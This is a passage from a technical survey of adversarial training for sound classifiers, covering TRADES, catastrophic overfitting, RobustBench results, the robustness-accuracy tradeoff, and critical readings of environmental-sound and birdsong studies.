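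The TRADES loss has one term for each part. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), it is

L(f(x), y) + β · max KL(p(x + δ) ‖ p(x)),

where p(x) is the model's list of label probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far two such lists differ, and is zero when they are the same. For two lists p and q, it is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ).

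Suppose a two-class model gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on a clean clip and 0.6 under attack. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.31. With β = 1 the total is 0.42, and with β = 5 it is 1.66, nearly all of it from the divergence. A larger β therefore gives more weight to keeping predictions the same under attack than to making them correct. A very large β would favour a model that makes the same prediction for every clip.

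The second term doesn't use the label. If the model gives the same wrong output for a clip with and without the attack, the divergence is zero, whereas the PGD training loss would still be high. Developers can therefore apply this term to unlabelled recordings.

Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the weights as well as the inputs. After perturbing the inputs, the training program moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. According to Heinrich and colleagues, this flatter loss helps robustness carry over from the training data to new data.

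RobustBench, the leaderboard for image defences, has tested the last three methods on the same architecture, WideResNet-34-10, trained without additional images.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 85.36% | 56.17% |

A similar network with ordinary training has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% under attack. The three entries also differ in training schedule and other details, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The original result has held up, since Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy under their own 20-step attack and AutoAttack lowered that by less than two points. Some other defences on the leaderboard fell below 1%.

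### What the attack steps cost

An ordinary update needs one forward and one backward pass. PGD with K steps adds K more of each, so ten-step training needs about eleven times as many passes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the actual compute a little lower, at nine times that of a regular iteration.

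A rough count of the computation explains the difference. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of work, a backward pass takes about 2, one for the gradients inside the network and one for the gradients of the weights. An attack step can skip the weight gradients, so ten steps take 20 units. An ordinary training update takes 3. TRADES, which Bartoldson and colleagues used, needs a clean and a perturbed pass for each update, which takes 6 units. With the ten attack steps, the total is 26 units, or 8.7 times the work of an ordinary update. At that rate, a five-hour training run takes nearly two days. The tenfold increase that Dettmer and colleagues found with audio is close to this estimate.

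Developers can save most of this time by attacking with a single FGSM step, which roughly doubles training time instead of multiplying it by nine. "Free" adversarial training also saves time by using each backward pass both to improve the perturbation and to update the weights.

### Sudden failure of single-step training

Networks trained on single-step attacks can abruptly lose their robustness to PGD while still resisting FGSM, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) show a network whose accuracy under 50-step PGD collapses partway through single-step ℓ∞ training, around the time its gradients grow sharply.

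The two-variable example used earlier to compare FGSM with PGD shows how single-step adversarial training can fail. FGSM overshot to a point where the loss was no higher than at the start, while PGD found a higher loss elsewhere within the budget. Single-step training penalises a high loss only at the point FGSM reaches, so it can produce a network whose loss is low at that point but high between there and the original input. The network then appears robust when tested with FGSM but remains vulnerable.

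*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) used AutoAttack to compare training methods at four budgets. At the two largest budgets, networks trained with free adversarial training had 0% accuracy, while those trained with ten-step PGD had 22.3% and 11.5%.

One remedy is a random start before the FGSM step, though it helps less at larger perturbation budgets. A network trained this way reaches 43.21% on RobustBench, almost matching a larger network trained with the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues. Another remedy, GradAlign, penalises changes in the gradient's direction within the perturbation budget, but requires extra computation.

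Mehouachi and Jabari trace the failure to gradients that depend on only a few input values. They measure the effective number of values as

PR₁ = (‖G‖₁ / ‖G‖₂)²,

which is 16,000 if 16,000 entries are equally large and 1 if a single entry is nonzero. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and FGSM's step is √(PR₁ / n), where n is the number of input values. If only 160 of 16,000 samples matter, the cosine is 0.1 and the angle is about 84 degrees, so FGSM moves almost at right angles to the gradient. Their method switches to a norm closer to ℓ2 when the gradient is concentrated.

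Near-silent passages can dominate a waveform's gradient, which would make PR₁ small. If Mehouachi and Jabari's explanation is right, single-step training on waveforms should therefore be especially prone to collapse. Developers can check for collapse by running PGD on a few validation clips after each pass through the training data.

### Why robustness may need more data

A linear model shows how an attacker can exploit a small dataset. Suppose 16,000 of the model's inputs are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a few useful inputs together add 30 to the correct label's score. A simple training method sets each weight to the average, over 400 clips, of the input times the label (+1 or −1). The noise inputs should get a weight of zero, but chance gives them weights of about 0.04 in size, some positive and some negative.

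On a clean clip, the contributions of the chance weights mostly cancel, shifting the score by about 6 in either direction, which rarely matters against 30. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can make them all lower the score, subtracting 0.1 × 16,000 × 0.04 = 64. With four times as many training clips, the chance weights would be half as large and the attack would subtract 32. Limiting the reduction to about 6 would take a hundred times the original number of clips, or 40,000.

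One objection is that this training method is naive. An ℓ∞ attack lowers a linear model's score by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training penalizes every unnecessary weight and would shrink many of them to zero. Better methods can make up for some of the missing data, but the linear model alone doesn't show how much data a deep network needs.

Experiments do suggest that data are a bottleneck. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, which develops more slowly than catastrophic overfitting and affects PGD training too. Robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls substantially as training continues. Developers can limit this drop by keeping the version of the model that does best on validation data.

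Entries on RobustBench for one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, improve as researchers add synthetic images, which they produce with generative models:

| Synthetic images added | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million, from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

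Training methods also improved over these years, so more data explains only part of the gain. The last row suggests that the quality of synthetic data matters as much as the quantity. ESC-50 has only 2,000 recordings, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, not counting synthetic ones.

### The record on small photographs

As of April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. They trained it on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. *VanillaBench* puts a modified version of this network first, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks that version second because an attack adapted to the modification lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

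The best network still fails on more than a quarter of small photographs under changes of 3%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to predict the effect of further scaling. They estimate that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

The 90% ceiling may reflect the test as much as the networks. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best model. Assuming they would have recognised all the other attacked images, their average accuracy was 90.46%. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. A fixed perturbation budget on sound could similarly drown out a faint bird call. However, three team members are a small sample,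 and the extrapolation in computing power covers nine orders of magnitude.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation for slow progress on adversarial robustness. Starting from random noise, they generated images that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. For an undefended network, these images vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, while natural photographs of one class vary in roughly 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change to the image is enough to move it into the set.

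Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, as this account predicts. The correlation doesn't show which property causes the other. The simplified model also doesn't fully explain real attacks, because it puts a random image at an ℓ2 distance of about 7 from a full-dimensional set, while the CIFAR-10 budget allows at most 1.7.

### Must accuracy suffer?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness and accuracy may conflict. Such a conflict can arise in a hypothetical task of telling apart two bird species that differ in one loud cue and 400 faint ones. The loud cue is +1 for the first species and −1 for the second, but its sign is reversed in 10% of recordings. Each faint cue averages +0.1 for the first species and −0.1 for the second, with independent noise of standard deviation 1.

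Averaging the faint cues reduces the noise to 0.05, and a classifier that uses the average is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.2 can shift each faint cue by 0.2 towards the other species, which reduces that classifier's accuracy to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the loud cue is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. No classifier can do better under attack, because the attacker can erase all the information in the faint cues by shifting them by 0.1. In this example, robustness lowers clean accuracy by at least 7.7 points, regardless of the amount of data.

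Real classes may not overlap in this way, however. If any two recordings with different labels differ by more than 2ε in at least one value, the regions that an ℓ∞ attacker can reach from them never meet. A classifier could then label every point in each region correctly and be both accurate and robust. Heinrich and colleagues cite an argument that a locally Lipschitz classifier, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any small change in its input, can achieve both. On this view, today's loss of accuracy comes from imperfect training and too little data.

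The two arguments are compatible, since the first applies when classes overlap within the perturbation budget and the second when they don't. But the second shows only that a good classifier exists, not that training can find it.

In practice, robust models have been considerably less accurate on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.59 points of clean accuracy. For the 41 models with an exact match, the average loss was 7.92 points, with individual losses from 2.18 to 15.76. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average loss was 17.47 points, or 13.96 for exact matches.

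Some results also suggest that the loss of clean accuracy can shrink. Clean and robust accuracy rose together in the table of synthetic data above. One RobustBench entry, which combines several networks, reaches 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher than the undefended baseline's, though the baseline is a single, smaller network.

All these comparisons use clean test images that resemble the training images. When the test data differ, adversarial training may suppress the cues that would have failed anyway, and clean accuracy may improve, as it did in Heinrich and colleagues' birdsong experiments.

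### Outside the chosen budget

The min–max objective covers only the set of perturbations that the developer chooses. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.004 covers the faint hiss from the earlier comparison of norms but not the loud click, although their ℓ2 norms are almost equal. For a clip of 16,000 samples, training with an ℓ2 budget of r covers the full ℓ∞ ball only up to a radius of r/√16,000, or about r/126. Mehouachi and Jabari found that ℓ2 training resists catastrophic overfitting but provides limited robustness to ℓ∞ attacks.

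Adversarially trained networks may generalise to perturbations not used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and it kept good accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with norms up to 4.5. The perturbations allowed by the two budgets partly overlap, since changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 norm of 8.4. The ℓ2 accuracy was measured with PGD alone, so it is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest ℓ2 attack.

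The training objective also doesn't cover larger perturbations of the same kind. The digit classifier did at least as well against perturbations below its training budget as against those at the budget, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3. One likely reason is that training does little to widen a margin that is already sufficient. Developers could train with a larger ε, but the network would then lose more of the faint cues that help it classify clean data.

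### Face-forgery detectors trained on one attack

In the January 2026 benchmark *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas show that the protection from adversarial training can be narrow. They retrained five detectors that distinguish real faces from forged ones, using 80% clean and 20% adversarial images for each. They then tested the detectors against FGSM, four-step PGD and FPBA, an attack that also alters an image's frequency content. Because these are image models, the results are only suggestive for audio.

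The table gives attack success rates after FGSM training, in the setting that the benchmark calls white-box.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.05% | 53.8% | 35.9% |
| UCF | 0.3% | 51.8% | 41.8% |
| SPSL | 0.2% | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| SRM | 1.4% | 7.9% | 45.9% |
| RECCE | 0.05% | 72.0% | 24.9% |

FGSM training almost eliminated the FGSM failures, but PGD still succeeded in 8% to 72% of cases. This resembles catastrophic overfitting but may have a different cause, because after PGD training, PGD succeeded in at most 0.3% of cases while FGSM, normally the weaker attack, succeeded in 7% to 43%. The detectors seem to have learned to recognise traces of the particular attack used in training.

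The benchmark's design makes this plausible. Serrano and colleagues computed the test perturbations on the original, undefended detectors and applied them to the retrained ones. Here "white-box" means only that the original and retrained detectors shared an architecture and training data. An attacker with the retrained detector's own gradients would probably succeed more often, so even the near-zero rates are not evidence of robustness to a true white-box attack.

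Training on all three attacks lowered their average success rate in this setting from 85.7% to 1.1%. That benefit disappeared on faces from a second dataset, where the rate was 59.1% with the same architecture, compared with 53% for detectors without adversarial training. Performance on the second dataset's clean images improved slightly under every strategy the benchmark reports.

### Predictions that audio experiments can test

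The first prediction is that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean recordings. A fair test trains two models with the same architecture, data and random seeds, one with adversarial training and one without, and compares them on clean recordings from the same source as the training set. The image results suggest a loss of several percentage points, perhaps more with many classes or little data. Higher accuracy on recordings from a different source wouldn't contradict the prediction.

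Robust accuracy should also fall quickly once the attack's perturbation budget exceeds the one used in training. To test this, experimenters need to run attacks at several budgets above and below the training budget.

Adversarial training should protect less well against changes it never included, such as a perturbation limited by another norm, a filter or an echo. Experimenters can measure this by comparing the gain in accuracy under the training attack with the gain under the new change. For models trained with FGSM, the first new attack to test should be PGD at the same budget.

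## Adversarial training tested on environmental sounds

Three groups of researchers have trained classifiers of environmental sounds, such as sirens, drills and barking dogs, to resist attacks. All three found that the training made attacks less effective, but they reported different effects on clean accuracy. Each group used a different training attack and a different limit on the perturbation.

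| | Sallo and colleagues, 2020 | Lu and colleagues, 2023 | Dettmer and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training attack | FGSM | APGD | PGD restricted to filters |
| Limit on the perturbation | ℓ2 norm of 3, or none | Signal-to-noise ratio | Gain of 1 ± ε in each band |
| Clean accuracy after training | 7 to 29 points lower | Not compromised | Slightly lower |

### Six networks trained on FGSM examples

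In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) trained six networks on four types of spectrogram, using clips from UrbanSound8K and ESC-50. The most accurate combination was ResNet-56, an image-recognition network, with a wavelet spectrogram and a tonnetz chromagram, which describes the pitches in a sound and their harmonic relations. They then trained the networks on FGSM examples and tested them against six attacks, some targeted and some untargeted.

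Clean accuracy fell by about 7% to 29%. The paper calls this both a "percentage drop" and a "drop ratio", which are different quantities. For a network that starts at 90%, a 29% drop leaves 61% if it means percentage points and 64% if it means a share of the original accuracy. Either way, the largest losses exceed the 2 to 16 points that *VanillaBench* found for robust CIFAR-10 models with an exactly matching baseline.

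The gain in robustness is harder to measure. Sallo and colleagues express attack success as an area under a curve (AUC) with a maximum of 100%. With the perturbation's ℓ2 norm limited to 3, the AUC was about 49% to 59% for the adversarially trained networks. If the curve plots the fooling rate against the size of the perturbation, as in Esmaeilpour and colleagues' later comparison of spectrograms, the AUC is the average fooling rate over all sizes up to the limit.

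Such an average can hide large differences. Suppose one network's fooling rate rises steadily from zero to 100% as the perturbation grows to the size limit, while another's is 50% at every size. Both have an AUC of 50%, but at the limit the attack fools the first network on every clip and the second on only half of them. A score of 55% therefore doesn't show on how many clips an attack with a perturbation norm of 3 would fail.

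The limit of 3 is also hard to interpret without knowing the range of the cell values. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, an ℓ2 norm of 3 corresponds to a typical change of 0.023 per cell. That is 2.3% of the range if the cells run from 0 to 1, but less than 0.01% if they run from 0 to 255.

When Sallo and colleagues removed the limit, the fooling scores rose above 90% again. Any classifier will fail such a test if the attack searches well enough, because an attacker without a limit can replace the sound of a siren with a dog's bark. The size of the perturbation needed is therefore what matters. The paper's second measure, ε_r, is the ratio of the perturbation norm needed after adversarial training to the norm needed before. It ranged from 1.4 to 2.9.

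This ratio is better evidence than the AUC because the units cancel out. It may still overstate the improvement, because FGSM training can produce misleading gradients, which would lead an attack to use a larger perturbation than necessary. But the networks did become harder to fool with at least one attack other than FGSM, since otherwise the ratios for the other attacks would all have stayed close to 1.

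An article by ÉTS, the engineering school in Montreal, about the study claims that the larger perturbations would be impractical to use unnoticed, but the ratios don't support that. If they applied to a waveform, a factor of 2.9 would make the perturbation about 9 dB louder. Subramanian and colleagues' iterative attacks on undefended log-mel networks produced perturbations roughly 50 dB below the recording, and adding 9 dB would still leave them about 41 dB below it. Those attacks used other networks and changed the waveform, so the comparison is rough, but a very faint perturbation can easily remain faint when tripled. The article's other conclusion, that adversarial training is a trade-off, not a remedy, fits the results better.

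### Could test clips have leaked into training?

Sallo and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of the clips to training and 30% to testing, and they do not mention the datasets' official folds. Random splitting is a serious problem with UrbanSound8K. According to its dataset card on Hugging Face, each file name identifies the original recording, the occurrence of the sound within it, and the slice taken from that occurrence. A long siren may therefore supply several clips. *ESResNet* (2020) adds that successive clips share part of the original track, so a random split can put some of the same audio in both sets.

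If two clips come from the same recording and one is in the test set, the other has a 70% chance of being in the training set. If five clips come from the same recording and one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%.

Sallo and colleagues also added pitch-shifted copies of the clips but did not state whether they made them before or after the split. If they made them before, altered versions of test clips would have ended up in the training set, creating a second leak that affected ESC-50 as well as UrbanSound8K.

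Their clean accuracies on UrbanSound8K, 86% to 91% before adversarial training, look somewhat high. *End-to-End Audio Strikes Back* (2022) lists results on the official folds:

| Training before UrbanSound8K | Accuracy on the official folds |
|---|---|
| None (four networks) | 81.5% to 85.5% |
| AudioSet, in one case with ImageNet photographs too (four networks) | 88.1% to 90.8% |

The 2020 networks matched systems pretrained on a much larger sound collection. Leakage would produce this result, but a good choice of spectrogram might too, and this comparison can't show which one did. Results from a single split are also hard to compare with those from the ten folds, because the folds differ in difficulty. The dataset's creators warn that models tend to score much higher when tested on fold 10 than on fold 1.

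*UniqueShip* (2026), a study of ship sounds, gives an idea of how much leakage can affect scores. It compares random splits of two collections of underwater recordings with splits that keep every ship in either training or testing. The score was F1, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. When the ships were kept separate, F1 was 13 to 14 points lower on the DeepShip collection and 61 points lower on VTUAD. VTUAD's random split assigned short segments to training or testing, whereas DeepShip's assigned longer recordings. UrbanSound8K resembles VTUAD in that its short clips come from longer recordings, although its classes and sources differ.

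Leakage would affect the two main findings of the 2020 study differently. It would make the networks look more robust, because a network is likely to be unusually stable on a clip that closely resembles one it trained on. The attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time, and a clean split would be unlikely to lower that rate. The ratios of 1.4 to 2.9 are less secure, because adversarial training may have taught the networks to resist perturbations around particular recordings that reappeared in the test set.

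Leakage could make the measured drop in clean accuracy too large or too small. For example, if leakage added eight points to an ordinary network's score but only three to the adversarially trained network's, because adversarial training makes clips harder to memorise, the measured drop would be five points too large. If leakage added more to the adversarially trained network's score, the measured drop would be too small. Repeating the experiment on the official folds would show the true drop and would take little work.

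### Training with a budget in decibels

Three years later, Lu and colleagues reported robustness without the loss of clean accuracy. They set the perturbation budget by signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and trained with APGD, and say they are among the first to use it for adversarial training on audio.

Setting the budget this way should help training as well as measurement. With a fixed norm, the perturbation could drown out a quiet recording of children playing, and the network would then be trained to label what is mostly noise as "children playing".

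The SNR is measured against the whole clip, however, not just the labelled sound. UrbanSound8K marks each labelled sound as foreground or background. If a dog barks in the background, 15 dB below the traffic, a perturbation 20 dB below the whole clip is only about 5 dB below the bark, and the attack can concentrate it on the frequencies and moments at which the dog is audible. An attack at 20 dB SNR is therefore harder for the classifier to withstand on such clips than the figure suggests.

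Lu and colleagues also adapted CutMix, a method from image recognition that cuts a piece out of one training example and fills the gap with a piece of another. In a four-second clip of a siren, the program might replace one second with a dog's bark. In the standard form of CutMix, the label changes in proportion, here to 75% siren and 25% dog, and the loss becomes

−0.75 · ln p(siren) − 0.25 · ln p(dog).

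This loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the network gives exactly those two probabilities. A network that gave the siren 99% and the dog 1% would have a loss of 1.16, so the method discourages extreme confidence. It also lets developers combine the 8,732 clips in UrbanSound8K in an almost unlimited number of ways.

Combining CutMix with adversarial training improved robustness on UrbanSound8K. This is consistent with evidence from images that robust training needs a great deal of data, because mixing clips is an easy way to add variety. However, mixed clips cannot replace new recordings, since every siren in them comes from the original recordings.

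DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, funded the project under the title "Adversarially Robust Ship Sound Classification". An opponent has an obvious reason to disguise a ship's sound, although the ship cannot directly add a perturbation to the classifier's audio files.

### Why only one of the two lost much accuracy

The difference between the 2020 and 2023 results has at least four possible explanations, and no experiment has separated them.

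The simplest explanation is the size of the budget. Lu and colleagues may have found no loss because theirs left most of the useful detail intact. In the earlier example of two bird species, a robust classifier facing a budget of 0.2 had to discard the faint cues and rely on the loud one, which is right 90% of the time. With a budget of 0.02, the average of the faint cues would still be right in 94.5% of attacked recordings, so a robust classifier would not need to discard them. For the same reason, "without compromising clean accuracy" is a stronger claim at an SNR of 20 dB than at 60 dB, where the perturbation has a thousandth of the recording's amplitude.

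A difference in training attack seems less likely to explain the result on its own. At the same budget, APGD finds more harmful perturbations than FGSM, which makes training harder and should, if anything, lower clean accuracy more. But the budgets may have been set in different norms. FGSM in its usual form gives the perturbation the largest ℓ2 norm that an ℓ∞ budget allows, whereas an ℓ2 attack concentrates its changes on the input values that most affect the loss. FGSM training may therefore have used inputs that were less like real recordings.

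Whether an attack alters the spectrogram or the waveform could matter for a similar reason. Sallo and colleagues altered spectrograms, and an unrestricted attack on a spectrogram can create combinations of cells that no sound would produce. Learning to resist them uses some of the network's capacity without helping it classify any playable recording. SNR is a property of waveforms, which suggests that Lu and colleagues trained against perturbations that a sound file could contain.

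Finally, the random split may have inflated the clean accuracy of the undefended networks in 2020, which would have left more room for it to drop. This would be a measurement error, while the other three explanations concern the training itself.

A developer could first test the effect of the perturbation budget by training one network on the official folds at SNRs of 60, 40, 30 and 20 dB, with everything else unchanged. If clean accuracy stays steady down to 40 dB and then falls by ten points, both papers' results could be correct for their own settings.

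### One gain for each frequency band

Dettmer and colleagues focused on what kinds of perturbation are realistic rather than how large they may be. Their attack multiplies each mel band by a gain that stays constant throughout the clip, much like a graphic equaliser.

The filter attack by Dettmer and colleagues has a close predecessor, although they call their work the first on such attacks, as far as they know. O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) also attacked audio by adjusting a filter with a simple form of gradient descent, and played the results through the air. Interactive Audio Lab's *Audio Adversarial Examples* describes that filter as varying over time, which gives the attacker more freedom. Dettmer and colleagues hold the gains constant, which is closer to the effect of a fixed microphone or room.

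Write hᵢ for the gain of band i, xᵢⱼ for the original spectrogram at band i and frame j, and Gᵢⱼ for the gradient of the loss at the same place in the filtered spectrogram. The attack starts with every gain at 1, which leaves the sound unchanged, and repeats

hᵢ ← clip(hᵢ + α · sign(Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all frames and the clip function keeps each gain between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The attack stops as soon as the label changes or the allowed steps run out. Unlike standard PGD, it has no random start.

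This budget is uneven in decibels. The paper refers to mel spectrograms without mentioning a logarithm, so the following figures assume that each cell holds an energy.

| ε | Largest boost | Largest cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 dB | 0.5 dB |
| 0.5 | 1.8 dB | 3.0 dB |
| 0.9 | 2.8 dB | 10.0 dB |
| 1.0 | 3.0 dB | Complete silence |

The assumption matters because multiplying a logarithm by a gain does not act as a filter. A gain of 1.1, meant as a boost, would move a cell with a natural log-energy of −6 to −6.6, making it quieter.

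The printed update rule also omits the factor xᵢⱼ. Since the filtered cell is hᵢxᵢⱼ, the chain rule gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the gain hᵢ as Σⱼ Gᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, but the printed rule sums only Gᵢⱼ. This can reverse the direction of a step, because the logarithm applied after filtering makes the gradient Gᵢⱼ very large in quiet frames.

A band might have an energy of 1 in a loud frame and 0.001 in a quiet one. If the loss rises by 0.5 per unit of log-energy in the loud frame and falls by 0.1 per unit in the quiet frame, a higher gain raises the loss with a slope of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, because it raises both log-energies equally. The gradients with respect to energy are 0.5/1 = 0.5 and −0.1/0.001 = −100. The printed rule adds these to get −99.5, so it lowers the gain and therefore the loss.

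If the released code follows the printed formula, the attack is weaker than it could be. A correct version would cause more failures, so the finding that undefended models are vulnerable would still hold. The accuracies after adversarial training would be less reliable, because both training and testing would have used the weaker attack.

### Gradients compared with random filters

Dettmer and colleagues also tried random filters within the same limits to check whether the gradient helped. They tested both methods on the ESC-50, Speech Commands, and NSynth datasets. NSynth contains 305,979 musical notes, and the networks had to name the instrument for each one. All the networks were copies of PaSST or CNN14 and started from weights trained on AudioSet.

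The gradient gave PGD a significant advantage over random search in every case except CNN14 on NSynth. Random search is more competitive here than it would be on a waveform because there are few gains to search. If every gain affects the loss equally and the loss is roughly linear, the best of 1,000 random filters should lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. That is about 23% of the increase from the best possible filter with CNN14's 64 bands and about 17% with PaSST's 128, compared with 1.5% for 16,000 independent waveform samples. Random search might therefore come close to PGD on CNN14 when the gradient gives a poor direction.

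Neither method reliably found the filter that erases the sound at ε = 1, possibly because Dettmer and colleagues had randomly varied the volume of the training clips. This teaches a network to ignore moderate changes in overall loudness, so the first steps towards silence would barely raise the loss, even though the last one would destroy the recording.

The undefended networks lost accuracy on all three datasets even at small values of ε. Their training had included SpecAugment, which blanks out random frequency bands and stretches of time, and mixup, which blends clips. The random changes from these methods did not prepare the networks for gains chosen to cause an error. Dettmer and colleagues provide audio examples to show that filters with a small ε are hard to notice, but they leave a formal listening test to future work.

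### Training on filters

Dettmer and colleagues then trained PaSST against the filter attack, with a separate network for each dataset and each ε from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. They plot accuracy against the ε used in the test.

Every adversarially trained network, including the one trained with ε = 0.1, resisted the filters much better than the undefended networks. Accuracy declined once the test ε exceeded the training ε, as expected from theory. Clean accuracy dropped slightly, which Dettmer and colleagues consider reasonable for networks trained at small ε. They advise developers to choose ε based on the conditions in which the model will be used.

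ESC-50 remained the easiest dataset to attack. The most likely reason, which Dettmer and colleagues suggest cautiously, is that it has only 1,200 training clips. Speech Commands and NSynth are many times larger, but they also involve different tasks. Training on random subsets of 1,200 clips from each would show how much of the difference comes from size.

The undefended networks were trained in sets of five, but each adversarially trained network was trained only once, so a small difference in clean accuracy might come from the random seed. One fold of ESC-50 has 400 clips, so an accuracy of 95% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 points. A one-point drop from that accuracy would be hard to distinguish from chance without comparing the models clip by clip.

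The test also used the same attack as the training. Random filters would have been a useful second test because they do not depend on gradients. If they had fooled an adversarially trained network more often than PGD did, that would have exposed gradient masking. An attack with random starts and several step sizes would have been better still, especially since the paper gives neither the step size nor the number of steps.

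The stopping rule may also have made training easier. Standard PGD training keeps raising the loss for a fixed number of steps. An attack that stops at the first wrong label produces examples just beyond the decision boundary, which are easier for the network to learn. If the training used that rule, it could help explain why clean accuracy fell so little.

Training time increased by up to tenfold on Nvidia's H100 processors, with the largest increases for NSynth and Speech Commands. The attack still takes a lot of computation despite the small number of gains, because each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, whether the attacker controls 128 values or 100,000.

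### Does training on noise protect against filters?

Together, the studies suggest that adversarial training makes sound classifiers harder to fool with perturbations of the kind and up to roughly the size used in training. The evidence on lost clean accuracy is weaker, with losses ranging from nothing to 29 points across three designs that differ in nearly every respect. The small loss reported by Dettmer and colleagues is the best documented for current networks, but it applies to filter attacks, which give the attacker far less freedom than noise does.

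None of the three studies tests whether a model trained on additive noise also withstands filters. Dettmer and colleagues compared their filter-trained networks only with undefended ones, and did not test the filter-trained networks on additive noise. This gap matters most for recordings that have not been attacked, because a new microphone changes the balance of frequencies, as a filter does, and does not add adversarial noise. Heinrich and colleagues come closer to testing such conditions by evaluating adversarially trained networks on field recordings of birds.

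Some protection should carry over, because applying a mild filter is equivalent to adding a small perturbation. If a filter changes the amplitude in every band by at most 10% without shifting the phase, the difference between the filtered and original sounds is at least 20 dB below the original. Multiplying the amplitude by 0.9 multiplies the energy by 0.81, so this covers all of Dettmer and colleagues' filters up to ε = 0.19. A waveform classifier that withstood every perturbation at an SNR of 20 dB would also withstand those filters. Withstanding every perturbation at 40 dB would ensure protection only up to ε = 0.02. A filter with ε = 0.5 can produce a difference only 11 dB below the original, well outside either limit.

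Training PaSST on filters is less likely to protect it against an attacker who alters each spectrogram cell separately. The filters cover only changes that 128 gains can describe, while the attacker can make many thousands of independent changes. A network could classify sounds correctly under every equaliser setting and still fail when a single frame changes.

The experiment would train three copies of one network with the same data and seeds. One would be undefended, one trained on additive noise at 20 dB, and one trained on filters with ε = 0.5. Testing all three under both attacks would give six robust accuracies. If the noise-trained network resists filters at ε = 0.1 but does no better than the undefended one at ε = 0.5, its protection comes only from the overlap between the two budgets. If it still does better at ε = 0.5, it has probably learned to rely on features that survive both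 kinds of change.

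## Adversarial training tested on birdsong, music and speech

Bird-monitoring networks learn from clear recordings but must classify noisy ones from the field, so they show how adversarial training affects a classifier when recording conditions change. Heinrich and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on this task. Adversarial training improved results on unattacked field recordings, but PGD attacks still defeated the networks at perturbation budgets well below the one used in training.

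### Two bird networks and seven test sets

The training recordings came from Xeno-Canto, a collection of bird sounds. The seven test sets contain five-second clips from sites in North and South America, Europe and Hawaii, with 21 to 132 species in each set. Heinrich and colleagues trained separate networks for each test set, using only the species that occur in it, so unfamiliar species can't explain a low score.

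The experiments used two kinds of network, ConvNeXt and AudioProtoPNet, each with about 88 million parameters. Both start with ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that turns the spectrogram into a grid of internal features called an embedding. ConvNeXt then scores the species with a linear layer. AudioProtoPNet instead compares the embedding with 20 learned prototypes per species, so users can see which characteristic sounds led to a label.

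For adversarial training, they combined TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs, with adversarial weight perturbation. To save time, they computed each input perturbation with a single FGSM step of ε = 0.1 on the normalised spectrogram. They tried two versions:

- In loss-based training, the step raises the classification loss.
- In embedding-based training, the step moves the embedding away from that of the clean clip, and ignores the label.

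The ordinary networks had the same data augmentation, which already included background noise, masked frequency bands and mixtures of several clips.

### Scores for precision and robustness

Average precision for one species is calculated from a list of clips sorted by the network's score for that species, highest first. For each clip that contains the species, the calculation takes the share of clips up to and including that one that contain it, then averages these shares. The class mean average precision (cmAP) is the mean of average precision over all species.

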